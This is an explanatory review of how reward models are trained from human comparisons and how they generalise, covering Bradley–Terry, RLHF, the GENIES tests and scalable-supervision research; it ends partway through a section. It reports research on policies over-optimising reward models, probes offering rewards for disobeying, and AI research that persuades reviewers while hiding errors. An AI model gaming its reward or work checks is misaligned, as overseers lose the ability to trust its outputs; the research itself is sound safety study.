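# Reward and preference models learned from human judgements, and how they generalise to new conditions

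## How reward models are learned from human judgements

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people will like an AI system's output. It takes a prompt and a response (or, for a robot, a record of its movements) and produces a single number, the score, which should be higher for outputs that people judge better. Developers use these scores to train other AI systems and to check or rank their outputs. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build the first ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, receiving rewards for what it produces and changing so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model instead of from a rule that a programmer wrote.

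For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that scores performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but it is hard to turn that ability into a formula over the robot's sensor readings. People could in principle score every attempt, but a learning system may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' behaviour and used a network to score the rest. This works well only if the network's scores match human judgement on the outputs that no person looked at.

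### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: people give feedback on outputs, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and they then train a policy (the model whose behaviour they want to change) to get higher scores from the reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the canonical example for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT in detail.

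OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers used these to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model that until then had only learned to continue text. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers gathered such rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking produces many comparisons with little effort. But the pairs within one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step.

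The researchers built the reward model from the fine-tuned GPT-3. They removed the last layer, which produces the next-word predictions, and trained the network to output a single number instead. They used a version with 6 billion parameters, even though their largest policy had 175 billion, because it saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable.

In the last stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. This stage requires no human labelling. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train the policy again.

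### The Bradley–Terry model

People supply choices, but the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B according to the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Together with this rule a reward model becomes a preference model, one that gives the probability that people prefer one option to another. To train it, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

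$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. If A had scored 5 points higher than B and the rater chose B, the loss would be about 5.

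The difference between the scores of A and B reflects how reliably people prefer A, not necessarily how much better it is. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss over those 100 labels is lowest when A's score is higher by 1. If 88 prefer A, the best difference is 2, and if 95 do, it is 3. A trivial improvement that everybody notices therefore gets a larger difference than an important one that divides the raters. In most datasets, each pair has only one or two labels, so even within the training data the network has to generalise from similar pairs to estimate how people would split.

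The comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the example above exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Because the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit. The data therefore can't show whether a poem that scores 3 is better than a piece of tax advice that scores 2. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, the researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

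This approach relies on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single score determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and the rater's identity doesn't. Real raters often violate these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better, and the unmodified formula treats such mistakes as extremely rare. The assumption that raters are interchangeable is harder to fix. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's labels produces a model of the average rater, who may not correspond to any actual person.

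Reward models use mathematics that is much older than neural networks. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to build measurement scales from pairwise comparisons. Psychologists applied it to sensations, such as the felt weight of objects, and to attitudes, such as how extreme a statement about capital punishment seems. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Chess ratings later took a similar form, in which the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who wins. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places today's preference learning in this tradition. Christiano and colleagues brought preference learning to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 by having people compare video clips one to two seconds long. About 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on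 the true reward, and 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to train one to do backflips. The method was soon applied to language models. By 2026, Lambert writes, RLHF had become one part of a longer training process, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models still matter most for problems where no such check exists.

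### Accuracy, calibration and the noise ceiling

Since raw scores have no fixed meaning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their held-out accuracy, their calibration, and how a policy trained on their scores behaves.

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training data in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Guessing gives 50%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half.

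Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For a reward model, the confidence on a pair is the larger of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are right. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. An error of 20% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

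Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing roughly how much people disagree with one another. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach given this disagreement. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and every other pair also splits 80 to 20. A model that always picks the majority's choice is then right 80% of the time, which is the ceiling. Two people drawn at random, however, agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement between raters, which most studies report, can therefore be well below the ceiling.

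In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. The model matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time. It therefore predicted a labeller's choice on unfamiliar material about as well as another labeller could. A better model might still be possible, because when labellers agree 66.9% of the time, the highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere from about 67% (if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest) to about 79% (if every pair is equally contested).

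### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shifts matter because a reward model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use "shortcut" to mean a feature that correlates with human preference without causing it. Length is the standard example. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A bias towards length does little harm while better summaries also tend to be longer, but a lot when length and quality stop being correlated, which can happen in several ways.

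The prompts may change, as when a developer trains a reward model on questions from one field and uses it to label answers in another. The responses may also change while the prompts stay the same, for instance because a different language model writes them. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls these prompt shift and response shift. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured them separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a small open reward model and a set of human comparisons between English summaries, and machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

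| Source texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses did far more damage than changing the prompts. LeVine and colleagues then replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, and found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This could be robustness, or it could mean that the model was partly judging the summaries without regard to the text they summarised. Slightly garbled summaries made the model overconfident, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. When the summaries were badly garbled, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. If this holds more widely, mild shifts are harder to notice than severe ones, because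 the model's confidence gives little warning of them. However, the study tested one small model on one task, and machine translation may blur the differences between summaries that the raters cared about.

A reward model may also be applied to people whose judgements it did not learn from. The InstructGPT researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new labellers and 72.4% on the labellers whose judgements the models had learned from. The small drop is encouraging, but the change was also small, because all the labellers came from the same pool and the researchers had screened and instructed them all. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a harder test, in which a reward model has to rank responses correctly for users who want different things. The researchers generated four responses to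 each prompt, with different linguistic profiles, and the best of 24 recent reward models picked the right one with 49.27% accuracy.

The remaining kind of shift is one that training itself brings about. As a policy learns to earn higher scores, its responses move away from those that people compared when the reward model was trained. They also move in a particular direction, towards whatever the reward model rates too highly. Christiano and colleagues ran into this with the video game Pong. When they collected human comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless identical rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better. Stiennon and colleagues added another safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point:

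$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction compares how likely the response is under the current policy, $\pi$, with how likely it was under the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more likely needs a higher score to offset the penalty. This slows the drift towards unfamiliar responses but does not rule out over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

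### Three kinds of judgement

Reward models learn from evaluative judgements, which are about how good, acceptable or preferable something is, such as which of two summaries is better. Perceptual judgements, by contrast, are about what is there, such as which of two lines is longer. Similarity judgements are about how alike things are, and researchers often collect them by showing people three pictures, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana, and asking which is the odd one out.

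Similar mathematics applies to all of these judgements. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) predicts choices from similarities using a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry. The more similar the hammer and the saw are, compared with the other two pairs, the more likely the banana is to be the odd one out. For such choices on THINGS, a collection of object images, the paper uses a noise ceiling of 67.8%, while guessing would give 33%.

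Success in modelling one kind of judgement may not carry over to another, even when both use the same formula. Judgements of which line is longer can be checked with a ruler, so disagreement is error, and asking more people usually helps. Comparisons between texts can't be checked this way, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. Casper and colleagues stress that approval can also differ from quality, for instance when a confident wrong answer wins people over. Similarity judgements don't rank items as better or worse. A network could place two medical answers close together, as most people would, without indicating that one of them contains a dangerous dose.

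## Sixty-nine tests of how reward models generalise

A reward model learns from people's judgements of quality, and on some tasks those judgements aren't reliable enough. If an AI system proposes a research programme or writes a very large piece of software, even experts may fail to tell good work from work that merely looks good, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn their mistakes. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied an alternative in which developers collect judgements only on tasks that people can check with confidence, and rely on the reward model to generalise to the rest. For example, a model trained on instructions such as "provide a grocery list for a healthy meal" would have to score attempts to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research".

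Nobody can test that jump directly, because nobody has the correct answers to test against. Clymer and colleagues built smaller jumps where they had the answers, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. If developers can't control how a reward model generalises in these cases, they have little reason to trust it where the stakes are higher.

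### How the tests work

Each of the 69 tests pairs a source dataset with a target dataset, both made up of instructions that each have a good and a bad response. The reward model learns from the source and then has to pick the good responses in the target. The tests fall into eight categories. The first six rows below cover what the researchers call "extreme" shifts, where source and target differ a lot. The last two rows contain probes, in which a particular wrong rule would lead the model to pick the wrong response.

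| Category | Example of a source | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history questions |
| Response quality | Code with one bug against code with four or more | Working code against buggy code |
| Difficulty | Easy Raven matrices (abstract pattern puzzles) | Hard Raven matrices |
| Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
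| Context | Maths questions | A fictional character who is good at maths |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Good responses are shorter | Good responses are longer |

The researchers had ChatGPT write many of the bad responses, asking it for failures that would be hard to spot. The labels therefore come mostly from how the researchers built the data, not from raters, and the tests measure whether a model has learned to recognise responses that follow the instruction, a narrower target than human approval. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average. Agreement was only 61% on a dataset where the task is to pick which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. That dataset is closer to ordinary preference data than most of the others.

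The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers turned it into a reward model by fine-tuning it on about 650 examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Accuracy on the target doesn't separate bad generalisation from a lack of ability. A reward model might fail on Spanish instructions simply because its base model saw little Spanish. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide by what the model could have achieved, and call the result elicitation:

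$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and $T$ is the accuracy the same base model reaches when trained on target data. If a reward model is 72% accurate on the target after training on the source, and $T$ is 90%, its elicitation is 80%. The measure doesn't correct for guessing. Random guessing gets half the pairs right, which gives an elicitation of 56% when $T$ is 90%.

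A related measure, differential elicitation, subtracts what the base model achieves with no fine-tuning at all:

$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

$Z$ is the accuracy of always picking the response with the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so text that resembles the model's training data usually has low perplexity. If $Z$ is 63% in the example above, fine-tuning has added 9 points, and differential elicitation is 10%.

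The ceiling $T$ is uncertain because training on the target can teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect it had learned a special-purpose procedure for them. They limited target training to 650 examples to reduce this problem.

### Strong results, and why they mislead

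LLaMA-30B often did well on the extreme shifts. After training only on Python instructions, it chose the right answer to 84% of US history questions, an elicitation of 87%. Python training also carried over to the version of Python with altered syntax, with an elicitation of 96%. Training on easy Raven matrices gave 75% on much harder ones (the paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another). These results could be read as evidence that the model had learned a general idea of what it means to follow an instruction.

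The probes contradict this. One of them says something like "Name an animal that barks, and don't answer in capitals, even though you would receive $100 if you did." The correct response is "dog" in lower case, since the offer of money doesn't override the instruction. Other versions offer a free personal trainer. The table below shows how models trained on the extreme-shift datasets did on several probes.

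| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Low-perplexity rule | Achievable ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Raven matrices | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Python | Questions about common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
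| Raven matrices | Flattery that repeats a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

These failures aren't all alike. An accuracy of 45.6% is close to chance, so the maths-trained model had no reliable way of telling obedience from disobedience once money came into the prompt. It wasn't consistently choosing the paid-for response. An accuracy of 12.4% is far below chance, so the model was consistently applying a rule, probably something like "choose the helpful answer", where the instruction asked for the opposite. On ordinary data that rule and "follow the instruction" pick the same responses, so the training data doesn't determine which one the model learns. Some results were better, and the model trained on Raven matrices handled the flattery probe almost perfectly.

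The low-perplexity rule predicted these mistakes well. Across the shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy correlated strongly with the rule's (r = 0.7). The model agreed with the rule on 70% of target examples but picked the correct response on only 66%, so it predicted which response looks like internet text better than which response follows the instruction.

The cause is less clear. The last layer of the reward model starts from random values, so its design doesn't favour likely text. Differences in ability don't explain the bias either, because almost every target was learnable and $T$ hardly correlated with accuracy. Clymer and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that models learn low perplexity as a shortcut. Low perplexity picks the right response in 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts, but there was only a weak relationship between how well this rule works on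 the source data and how much models rely on it (r = 0.2). When they trained on sources where the rule did worse than chance, the correlation disappeared but did not reverse. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable persona. That would explain why the bias persists when perplexity is a poor cue, but there is little evidence for it.

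Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probes. A developer who tested only on new subjects and languages would therefore see steady improvement with scale and miss the persistent failures on the probes. Larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule than smaller models' mistakes did. Small models' accuracy still predicted large models' accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.90 between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B across the 69 shifts.

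A small amount of target data sometimes fixed the problem. Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with flattery examples greatly improved accuracy on the flattery probe, but a bias towards short responses persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. Developers may therefore be able to fix failures that they know about and can write examples for, but this approach doesn't help with tasks where nobody can supply a correct label.

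### Reading the answer from inside the model

If the base model already represents something like "this response follows the instruction", finding that representation might work better than letting fine-tuning pick out whatever feature is easiest to learn. Clymer and colleagues compared seven methods on 15 varied shifts, selected from those on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly.

The best method was Mass Mean Shift. It runs the base model on good and bad responses from the source and records the activations (the numbers that the network computes internally). It then subtracts the average for bad responses from the average for good ones, which gives a direction that should point from bad to good. To judge a new pair, it subtracts the activations of one response from those of the other and checks whether the difference points the same way. It uses only the 48 attention heads (parts of the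 network) that best separate good from bad responses in the source.

Mass Mean Shift achieved an average differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA. A method that reached the ceiling on every shift would have scored about 48%. Mass Mean Shift was also better calibrated, but LoRA was more accurate when training and test data came from the same distribution (94% against 86%). In-distribution accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which method would generalise better.

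Even Mass Mean Shift did barely better than chance, or no better, on 6 of the 15 shifts. Most of its lead over LoRA came from the shift from short good responses to long ones, where it scored 63%. Random guessing would have scored 52% there, because the low-perplexity rule was wrong almost every time. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from no longer being systematically wrong, which is useful but falls well short of recognising good responses.

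The 69 tests also measure average accuracy, whereas training a policy against a reward model pushes the policy towards inputs on which the reward model fails. People can do all the tasks, so success would not show that the same methods work on tasks beyond human ability.

### Noticing an unfamiliar input

In GENIES, the prompts and responses change together. LeVine and colleagues translated them separately, and accuracy fell much further with translated responses than with translated prompts. The reward model was also overconfident on slightly garbled responses, but not on badly garbled ones. LeVine and colleagues caution that the original human labels may no longer apply to such badly garbled text, so good calibration there has little practical value. The translated responses behaved like text with about 15% of its words garbled, which is in the overconfident range.

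Since confidence gives little warning, they tried a different signal, the energy score, which researchers developed for detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers. For a pair of responses with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ it is:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right)$$

Higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar input. Confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, while energy also depends on how high they are. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.73 and an energy of −1.51. Scores of −1.8 and −2.8 give the same confidence but an energy of 1.49. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for classifiers and policies, converting raw outputs to probabilities discards their magnitude, which can help indicate whether an input resembles the training data.

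The energy score distinguished translated inputs from familiar ones only modestly well. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when both were translated. At the conventional threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, 60% to 72% of translated inputs would also pass as familiar.

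High energy is likely to be an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input for reward models in particular. A reward model is supposed to give bad responses low scores, so two bad answers to a familiar question also produce high energy. Training on comparisons also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so any link between level and familiarity is a by-product of training that a developer can't rely on.

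Another approach is to train several reward models on different parts of the data, or from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores. The method should catch inputs for which the training data doesn't determine the answer, but it would miss errors that all the models share. If the GENIES results are right, models built from similar base models would share errors such as a preference for text that looks like internet text.

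### What newer models have changed

The models in both studies are now old. Current reward models are built on better base models and trained on far more preference data, and researchers give them harder tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark, includes a test similar to the GENIES probes. It adds a precise constraint to a prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and the reward model must pick the only one of four responses that obeys it. A program checks the responses against the constraint, so a fluent response that ignores it counts as wrong.

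Fixed benchmarks can still make a reward model look better than it is. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the cases where reward models disagree most. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks to make them less familiar and collected responses from a pool of 20 language models. They compared ten reward models two at a time, and for each pairing selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' scores diverged most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided which response was better.

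The ranking differed substantially from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its contested cases, while the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does far better on the benchmark, agreed in 24.9%. The small model that LeVine and colleagues tested came eighth with 36.7%, ahead of two newer models.

These percentages cover only cases where two models prefer different responses. The judge agrees with only one of them each time, so the average over all ten models is close to 50% however good they are. A figure of 24.9% means that the judge sided with the other model in about three quarters of these cases, not that the model is wrong three quarters of the time. The result also depends on an AI judge and on how Luo and colleagues put the scores on a common scale. They set each model's lowest and highest scores to the ends of the scale, so a few extreme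 scores can make all of a model's other preferences look weak.

The bias towards familiar-looking text also appears in newer systems. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) examined three language models that check solutions to maths problems. The higher a solution's perplexity, the more the models tended to call it wrong. These models give verdicts instead of scores, so the bias isn't limited to LLaMA or to reward models with a single output.

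The form of a model's output may still matter. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested models that check whether a logical statement has been translated correctly into formal notation. A conventional reward model that scores whole answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar data and between 0.51 and 0.58 on six unfamiliar datasets, which is close to guessing. The best generative version, which gives its verdict through the language model's own word predictions, had an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar data and between 0.64 and 0.96 on the unfamiliar datasets. But on one of the six, a reward model that scores individual steps beat a simpler generative version by 0.77 to 0.60. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern for value models, which predict how much reward a policy will go on to earn. A generative value model had a modest advantage over a conventional one on familiar maths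 problems, and less than half the error on harder competition problems.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Of the eight GENIES categories, difficulty is the closest to the problem that motivated the study. Reward models might plausibly do well here, because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained evaluators on easy problems, then used them to choose among candidate answers to harder problems or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier paper as finding that language models fine-tuned on easy problems don't necessarily generalise to hard ones, but reward models can.

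Kordi and colleagues then tested the claim for language models much more finely. Earlier studies had mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade. They instead used the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $\beta$ is

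$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model competing against a problem instead of one response against another. They sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and when the gap was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than before training. Training on hard problems didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

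This appears to count against supervising hard tasks with easy data, but the evidence is limited in two ways. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers. They also found that human measures of difficulty had little to do with what was difficult for language models. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with model difficulty on one maths benchmark and at −0.08 on another. Supervision depends on which problems people can check. If the problems that people find easy include many that are hard for a model, a dataset of checkable problems may already cover a wide range of difficulty for the model. Such coverage would help explain why studies that use human difficulty tend to report more encouraging results, but it would not help with tasks that are hard for both people and models.

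Easy data can also help for uninteresting reasons. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) notes a case in which training on a single example improved a model's maths score, mostly because the model learned to format its answers correctly. Where a usable grader for harder material exists, training with it seems to help. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), policies trained with a language model as grader scored 43.4 after training on problems whose answers are hard for a formula-matching program to check, and 41.2 after training on problems whose answers are easy for it to check. The first set of answers was not necessarily harder for people to check.

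*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge. It argues that earlier tests were too easy because the most prominent difference between the examples was usually whether they were correct. One of the paper's methods learns a direction in a model's activations from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then uses it to judge harder material. The paper compares this method with others that use no labels, on Llama 3.1 models with no training beyond pretraining.

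Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a character to each maths problem who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. GENIES found the same problem in older models, which learned the most prominent feature that fit their training data, whether or not it was the one people meant.

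Easy-to-hard training had one clear success, which was telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The other methods did worse on this task once almost all their training examples were safe. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the maths. If it were equally confident about both, the maths would contribute 50%. Every method that worked without labels from the task stayed below 60%. Combining methods helped only in some cases. The models judged each statement without reasoning step by step, and neither this study nor that of Kordi and colleagues used a 2026 frontier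 model, so stronger models might do better.

Methods that need no labels are also limited when the target is a preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a made-up person who likes poems about the sun. The method searches for labels that fit together according to the language model, and it can't find this preference because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Some human judgements are needed to specify what people want.

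### Tasks that nobody can check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute assess the whole strategy for a case that may soon matter, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into making more advanced AI safe. Much of that research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Training on human approval would make the agents' work more convincing to reviewers, and the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

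A training proxy is a task that is related to the true task but easier to supervise. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned the proxy well might understand what makes models honest, or it might know only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty properly, nobody would notice. Researchers can't measure how well an agent generalises to the true task if they can't evaluate its performance on that task.

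Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on ever more checkable tasks alone will solve the problem. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so this progress may come more from direct feedback than from generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about ordinary drift between training and deployment, because developers can keep training on new data as it arrives. This works only if someone can label the new data.

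They think researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict it without testing the true task, or make the true task easier to evaluate. To make evaluation easier, for instance, AI systems could debate a question so that a human judge only has to settle a small part of it. Neither approach is ready. Debate and similar methods still require people to make difficult judgements, and they don't yet handle evidence whose errors are linked, as when ten studies all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

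On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objected that people would know AI-generated research contains errors and give it less weight, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than people being misled. This seems right where people know roughly how unreliable the work is, but they can't easily check whether they are discounting it by the right amount.

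Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research problems whose solutions appeared only after a model's training data ends. In both cases the researchers have a correct answer that the supervisor or the model lacks. These tasks would be much closer to the real problem than Raven matrices or US history, but extending the results from work that only experts can check to work that nobody can check would still rely on analogy.

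## What reward models memorise from human ratings

Reward models in ordinary use learn from people's ratings, unlike the models in the GENIES tests. These ratings are noisier and also reflect how the raters were recruited and the responses collected. Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models learn from two datasets of such ratings. They compared how well models rank a pair of responses with and without training on that pair.

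### Counterfactual memorisation

Suppose that models trained on a particular pair give the rater's choice a 0.95 probability of winning, on average, while models trained without it give 0.55. The difference, 0.40, is the pair's counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair left out}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a model gives to the response the rater chose, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over several models. A high value means that models get the pair right mainly because they were trained on it, and that training on the other pairs alone doesn't lead them to the same answer. A value near zero is ambiguous because the two terms could both be 0.95 or both be 0.30, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed them separately.

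A reward model that has learned a sound general rule still has to memorise the exceptions. Memorisation becomes a problem when the general rule is a shortcut and the memorised exceptions are the cases where people ignored the shortcut and judged on merit.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset. Each model used ratings from a different subset of the raters, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. The researchers left out whole raters instead of single pairs so that a model couldn't learn an excluded rater's tastes from that person's other ratings.

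| | PRISM | Community (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 1,400, from 38 countries | About 770, from India and the US |
| Pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of responses | 21 language models | One language model |
| What raters did | Scored each response from 1 to 100 | Picked the best of four |

The researchers fine-tuned all the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using LoRA. Most pairs were easy, meaning that the models ranked them correctly whether or not they had trained on them. Strongly memorised pairs were rare.

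To find out what distinguished the memorised pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They also included the datasets' information about the raters and the models that generated the responses. They then trained a small network to predict from this information how well the reward models would do on a pair. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each group of features contributed. The table shows the average size of these contributions, which aren't probabilities and are meaningful only relative to one another.

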